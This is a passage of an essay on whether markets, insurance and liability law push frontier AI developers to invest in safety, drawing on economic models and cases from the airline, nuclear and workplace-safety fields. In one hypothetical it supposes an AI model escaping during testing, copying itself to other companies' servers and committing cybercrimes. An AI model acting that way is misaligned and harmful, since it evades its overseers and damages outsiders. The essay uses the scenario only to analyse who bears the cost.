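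Fear of publicity also improves workplace safety. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers with serious violations, using a cutoff to decide which cases to publicize. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to separate the effect of the publicity from that of the violations. After a press release, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries, and one press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections.

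Johnson's explanation partly supports the market's defenders, because he found evidence that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from workers as well as from the government. But the workers could react because an inspector had found the violations and the agency had published them. Both studies show deterrence working with a regulator's help, not an industry becoming safe on its own.

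The evidence on learning comes from industries with many failures. Haunschild and Sullivan examined accidents and incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier failures had many different causes later had fewer failures, probably because managers who see varied failures look beyond the pilot for causes. One executive described two accidents in a single year, one in which a pilot took off without de-icing and another in which a maintenance crew forgot to replace engine covers. The airline eventually traced both to its pressure on staff to depart on time.

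This improvement cannot come from dangerous airlines dropping out, because it also appears when Haunschild and Sullivan compare each airline only with itself over time. The improvement was clearest among specialized airlines. The largest carriers did not benefit from variety in their own failures, but their records improved as the whole industry gained experience. Regulation and better technology may explain part of that.

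Organizations that launch rockets also learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Launch failures are hard to conceal, which helps organizations learn from them. Many launches carry no people, so a company can often survive a failure and apply what it learned.

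This kind of learning requires failures that are frequent, varied, visible and survivable. It is weakest at preventing a first catastrophe, when the firm has only its competitors' near misses to learn from and may ignore them. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the plane's water deflector five years earlier, which Air France had not made.

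## Whether the same pressures can work on frontier AI developers

An accident can drive a careless developer out of the market only if people can trace the harm to it, its victims can sue it or stop buying from it, and its customers can switch to another supplier. The developer also has to be driven out before it does its worst damage, and the government has to let it fail. Frontier AI developers meet most of these conditions at least partly for ordinary product faults, but very few for a catastrophe.

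### Tracing the harm and switching developers

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. AI harm is often hard to trace because the company that trained the model, the one that built an application on it and the one that deployed the application may all share responsibility. Developers also often don't disclose the safety problems they find in training and internal tests.

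Some AI harm may be easier to trace than it looks, because a few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other industries, and one fault can cause failures in all of them. If systems at dozens of unrelated businesses failed on the same morning, investigators would soon look for a model they had in common. They might still be wrong to blame the model, since the outages of November 2026 apparently had more to do with rushed software patches.

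Customers can switch to other developers, but *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes two obstacles. A business may have built its systems around one model, and a competing developer may not have enough computing capacity to take on many new customers at once. Switching also may not help much if the competitor's model has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that models from separate developers sometimes process information in similar ways and may share vulnerabilities.

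Easier switching might not make developers more careful. In Tsoy's account, if customers could switch freely, developers would cut prices until none of them made a profit from serving customers. Klein and Leffler's model implies that such a developer would risk only the profits it hopes to earn later by cutting quality.

### Customers and outsiders

A developer has a much stronger incentive to prevent harm when the victims are its own customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of chatbots that invent facts. These errors annoy customers and discourage banks from using AI for important work, so even if nobody sues, a developer that eliminated them would win business from its competitors.

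Suppose a model escapes during testing, copies itself to other companies' servers and commits several major cybercrimes. The victims are not customers, so the developer bears the cost only if courts or regulators impose it, or if the scandal alarms people the developer depends on. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, because the price of developing the product leaves out part of its cost to society.

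A rare disaster that hits customers falls between the two. If an AI coding agent introduced a bug that shut down a widely used computer system, the businesses affected would be furious. But they could not easily have judged the risk in advance, and a developer that spent heavily on preventing such a failure would have had no visible results to show them.

Trout argues that developers neglect rare catastrophes more than everyday faults. He cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to get "more" or "much more" priority. When the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the total stayed the same but fewer people chose "much more." That fits his argument, but a shift in survey answers after a change in wording is weak evidence of what companies spend. The incentives he describes are a better reason to expect neglect.

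### Whether there is time, and whether a developer could fail

Bengio and colleagues report that in early 2026 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. Among the firms that left after an accident, the median time to exit was 20 months. If AI progress continued at the same pace, the length of the tasks would grow more than sixfold in that time. A developer that took that long to leave would be running models far more capable than the one that caused the accident. If catastrophes are rare, most reckless developers will not have one that would reveal their recklessness.

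The government might also rescue a developer after a disaster. Trout thinks this would require both a disaster large enough to force an emergency response and a belief that the economy or national security depends on the company. US administrations of both parties have increasingly held this belief. Instead of an open bailout, the government could offer favorable loans or contracts. Developers who expect such help have less reason to prevent a disaster.

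However, a rescue is not certain. Trout's brief look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggests that the responsible companies got little charity, although they relied on the government's emergency services. He also notes that people who expect a public backlash against AI after a disaster should think a bailout less likely. The government could also keep a failed developer's models running under new owners. That would remove the managers and shareholders, which might be enough to end the recklessness if they were its source.

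### When the harm is larger than the firm

A judgment-proof firm cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, so it gains too little from preventing it. Steven Shavell is one of the economists who have analyzed this problem. In its simplest form, what a precaution is worth to the firm is

reduction in the chance of an accident × the smaller of the harm and what the firm can lose

Consider a developer worth $500 billion that could reduce the chance of an accident by one percentage point.

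| Harm the accident would cause | Expected saving to society | Most the developer can save |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $5 trillion | $50 billion | $5 billion |

In the last row, a precaution costing $20 billion would be an excellent investment for society, but shareholders would lose at least $15 billion by paying for it. The developer might save even less than the table shows, because victims may lose in court or never find out who harmed them. Even if they won, they would recover much less than $500 billion, because most of a developer's value is investors' hope of future profits. A disaster can destroy that value, leaving courts unable to transfer it to the victims.

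However, the risk of bankruptcy makes safety slightly cheaper for a firm, because money spent on safety is money the firm would otherwise lose if it went bankrupt. The discount is tiny for rare disasters. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent, $20 billion of precautions effectively costs the developer $19.6 billion.

Trout concluded that the judgment-proof problem was not the main distortion in the AI industry, though he had expected it to be. He asked whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on investors' willingness to put in more. He used valuations from early 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. By March 2026, $20 billion was about 5 percent of Anthropic's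 latest valuation and 2 percent of OpenAI's.

His conclusion is convincing for a $20 billion accident, but he based that figure on what insurers can pay rather than on how much damage AI could do. For a $5 trillion catastrophe, every developer is judgment-proof, and insurance would barely strengthen the incentive to take care. Adding $20 billion of cover to the $500 billion developer in the table would raise the value of its precaution from $5 billion to $5.2 billion, even if the insurer priced the risk perfectly. Even all US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of only about $1.1 trillion.

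Trout is probably right that commercial pressure matters more from day to day. He suspects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would behave much the same if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident. Both companies were losing money and racing for a market they expected to be immense. Trout cites a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm that mainly fears bankruptcy from poor profits takes even less care than we would expect from the judgment-proof problem alone, while one that mainly fears bankruptcy from lawsuits may take more care than society needs. A start-up that must impress investors every year is much closer to the first kind.

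### Why a provider may invest less than its clients want

Many businesses serve customers with AI that another company trained, and Tsoy models how the two companies divide the work of making it safe. In his example, several competing travel agencies use one provider's AI in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency takes the blame.

The companies move in this order:

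1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, for instance by collecting training data.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The clients compete for customers.

Each company anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves the model backward. Safety training lowers a client's cost per unit of sales, with diminishing returns:

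cost = a + b / S^β

Here S is the total amount of safety training, a is the cost that would remain even with perfect training, and b and β determine how much the client gains from more training. If a client would want K units of training on its own, and the provider's training is worth P units to it, the client adds only the difference, K − P. A client that wants 100 units adds 60 if it gets 40 from the provider, and nothing if it gets 150.

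Clients tend to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a safer client gains partly by taking its competitors' customers. The provider's investment helps every client at once, but the provider collects only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose a $60 million investment would be worth $10 million to each of ten clients. The industry would come out $40 million ahead. But if the provider's bargaining power gets it 40 percent of each client's gain, it collects $40 million and loses $20 million, so it doesn't invest. The clients would together have paid more to get the investment, but each one bargains separately, after the provider has decided whether to invest.

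Underinvestment is not inevitable in the model. With enough clients, the provider may do all the safety training itself. But more clients can also reduce safety, because tougher competition reduces the profits that pay for it.

Minimum standards help in this model. If a regulator sets a minimum for the provider, clients may cut back their own training, but total safety never falls. While clients are still adding some training, a moderate minimum even raises the industry's total profit, because it gets the provider to make investments that bargaining failed to reward. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, weak safety rules could backfire. Tsoy doesn't find this, partly, he believes, because the earlier model left out competition among clients. A minimum that is too strict may drive the provider out of the market or discourage clients from using AI. Tsoy also assumes perfect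 enforcement, which is a strong assumption because developers know much more than regulators.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. The accidents he considers are small errors that become steadily rarer with more training, and their costs fall on companies with contracts and reputations to protect. No outsiders are hurt, and no firm leaves the market because of an accident. Markets should work best under these conditions, yet the provider may still invest too little in preventing accidents. It would have even less reason to invest in preventing a catastrophe that mostly harmed outsiders.

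### What insurers cover and what they could demand

At the end of 2025, ordinary business insurance policies probably covered most AI failures so far, such as invented facts and copyright violations, according to brokers Trout cites. The policies rarely mentioned AI, but courts usually read ambiguous wording in the customer's favor. Insurers had begun adding exclusions for AI as losses grew. Start-ups such as Armilla and established companies such as Munich Re were selling policies written for AI, mostly for small and medium-sized product failures. Trout works for one of the start-ups, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

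Existing insurance policies almost always excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also capped the payout for any single claim. Insurers therefore had little reason to study whether a developer might cause a disaster, and they could not put a reckless developer out of business by refusing to insure it.

Trout would change this by requiring the few most advanced developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes, without the usual exclusions. No developer could buy the insurance from a company it alone owned. Insurers told him that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of that amount, but that cover much above $500 million would be hard to find. He therefore wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the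 government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly.

Two billion dollars of insurance would pay for 0.04 percent of a $5 trillion catastrophe, so the main benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions. If developers needed insurance to operate, the insurer could also shut down a developer before an accident, much as the Texas insurance rule removed risky oil producers.

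The nuclear industry offers the best precedent for frontier AI developers. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear operators realized that one careless company could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer that uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive fired by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Removing a manager this way keeps the plant and its engineers in service, and it can be done before anyone is hurt.

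But operators did not start policing one another until they had an accident, although they had been insured all along. Since 1975 they had also been required to share the cost of one another's largest accidents, but they paid only after an accident happened. This suggests that shared liability alone would not make AI developers police each other.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study cyber insurance, object that insurers will struggle to tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Trout replies that insurers can still demand particular precautions and charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale. A mutual insurer could also borrow engineers from its members. Trout's own history of insurance partly supports the objection. Cyber insurers had considered the kind of event that NotPetya turned out to be, and they made money in 2017 despite $3 billion of insured losses from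 the attack. Terrorism insurers had not considered anything like the attacks of September 11, 2001, and affordable cover disappeared afterward. A new kind of AI disaster could easily have the same effect.

A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would also have only a handful of members, all of them competitors. They might be too lenient with one another, or use their control over insurance to keep newcomers out of the market. A government regulator would need the power to overrule the insurer, as the nuclear regulator can revoke an operator's license even if the industry's institute disagrees.

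### Lawsuits instead of rules

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. An advantage of this approach is that the government doesn't have to know how to make AI safe. Developers know far more about their own models than the government does, and the threat of paying damages gives them a reason to use that knowledge.

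Existing law may not deter developers enough, however. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Courts may also struggle to decide whether a model's developer or the business that deployed it is liable. Stanciuc cites a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being legally responsible.

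Two proposals in Congress would fill part of this gap. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers to be liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, though victims would still have to argue about what was reasonable. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would go further and impose strict liability, so even a careful developer would have to pay.

Strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove fault, would help most with accidents that a developer can afford to pay for. Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of harm, and fault is so hard to prove that victims win only 40 percent of the time. Cutting the risk by one percentage point saves society an expected $1 billion but saves the developer only $0.4 billion. If victims no longer had to prove fault and always won, the developer would save the full $1 billion. For a $5 trillion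 catastrophe and a developer worth $500 billion, strict liability would raise the developer's saving from $2 billion to $5 billion, while society would save $50 billion. Victims would still have to show which company's model harmed them.

Insurance is another reason to prefer strict liability. In negligence cases, courts often compare a company's conduct with common practice in its industry. Trout points out that an insurer covering the whole industry could save money by keeping common practice undemanding. Under strict liability, it could save money only by preventing harm or disputing who caused it. He favors strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophes, with only the developer liable and a cap on what it owes. The cap would make insurance cheaper but bring back some of the judgment-proof problem.

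Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability might not work, and that it might curtail open-source AI and push developers into their customers' markets. The open-source objection is serious because a developer that gives its model away earns no fees to cover damages and cannot stop people from misusing the model. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes caused by the most capable models would spare most open projects, but it would still discourage developers from releasing the most powerful open models. People will disagree about whether that is a drawback or the purpose of the law.

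A developer might move into its customers' markets, running a legal or medical service itself rather than paying for mistakes it cannot control. Tsoy's model suggests the pressure to do this may be weaker than it sounds. If lawmakers moved some existing liability from customers to the developer, the developer would raise its fees to match, and safety and profits would stay the same. Who was liable would matter much more if the customer was too poor to pay, or if the victims were outsiders who previously could not sue anyone.

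### The best case for selection

The strongest argument that selection could still work for frontier AI rests on the small number of developers. Journalists, regulators and large customers can watch five companies much more closely than they could watch hundreds of crypto exchanges. If one of the five was responsible for most of the danger, removing it would make the industry much safer.

Large business customers could also make demands that ordinary users can't. A bank can ask a developer for test results, write penalties into a contract and delay a purchase until the developer fixes a fault. Swiss Post did much the same with Matternet's drones. But a bank will mostly ask about risks to itself. Trout adds that even business customers find AI systems hard to evaluate, because the models are complex, they change quickly and their training data is secret.

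Developers that lose money are unusually dependent on investors. OpenAI reportedly lost $5 billion in 2024, and its own projections implied a loss of up to $14 billion in 2026. If its investors had panicked after an accident, it could have run short of money in less time than GM took to give up on Cruise. But a scandal that bankrupted an independent developer might not hurt a more careless AI division of a rich company such as Google or Meta.

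Staff may have the most immediate power. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and a developer that lost its best researchers would lose much of its value. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and he soon returned. Employees can therefore overrule a board within days, but in this case they did so to reinstate a chief executive, not to punish the company for an accident. Many employees also own shares, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about problems that would lower the share price.

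These pressures are more likely to make a developer change its behavior or replace its managers than to force it to close. They would work best after an accident serious enough to alarm investors and staff but small enough for everyone to recover from, and the first serious accident may not be that size.

### Who would replace a removed developer

Even if an accident removed a reckless developer, others could take its place. Its staff could join competitors, and its customers could move to developers abroad or to open-weight models. In 2024 the United States produced about 65 percent of the world's notable AI models and China about 24 percent, according to figures in Bengio and colleagues' report. They note that governments may hesitate to slow their own developers if they think other countries won't do the same. Open-weight models are even harder to remove, because people keep the copies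 they have already downloaded even if the company that made them closes.

Whether removing a developer still reduces risk depends on where its customers go. Suppose the developer that leaves had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that the risk moves with its customers. If they all switch to developers half as dangerous, the risk falls to 0.5 percent. If a fifth of them instead choose an open-weight model three times as dangerous as the original, the total stays at 1 percent (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3). One reason to worry about this is that, in Tsoy's model, clients that use an open-weight model generally end up with less safety training in total, because no provider adds its own.

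A catastrophe could also begin in training or testing, before a model has any customers. In that case, the number of developers matters more than their market shares. Trout applies an idea called the unilateralist's curse, in which harm becomes more likely as more well-meaning people act separately, because only one of them has to misjudge the danger. If each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe, the chance that at least one does so is 23 percent with five developers and 40 percent with ten. If a company left the market and its researchers scattered among several start-ups, the risk could therefore increase.

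Removing a reckless developer can be worthwhile even if another company replaces it. A replacement that is months behind gives everyone else those months to prepare, and it may be more careful. Replacement also doesn't weaken deterrence, since the closed company's shareholders have still lost their money. But it makes any plan that relies on removing one company at a time less effective. Standards that apply to every developer selling in a country avoid part of this problem, because customers who leave one developer can't move to a less careful one there. The standards would not reach a foreign company that trains dangerous models at home, just as California could take Pony.ai off its own roads but not off China's.
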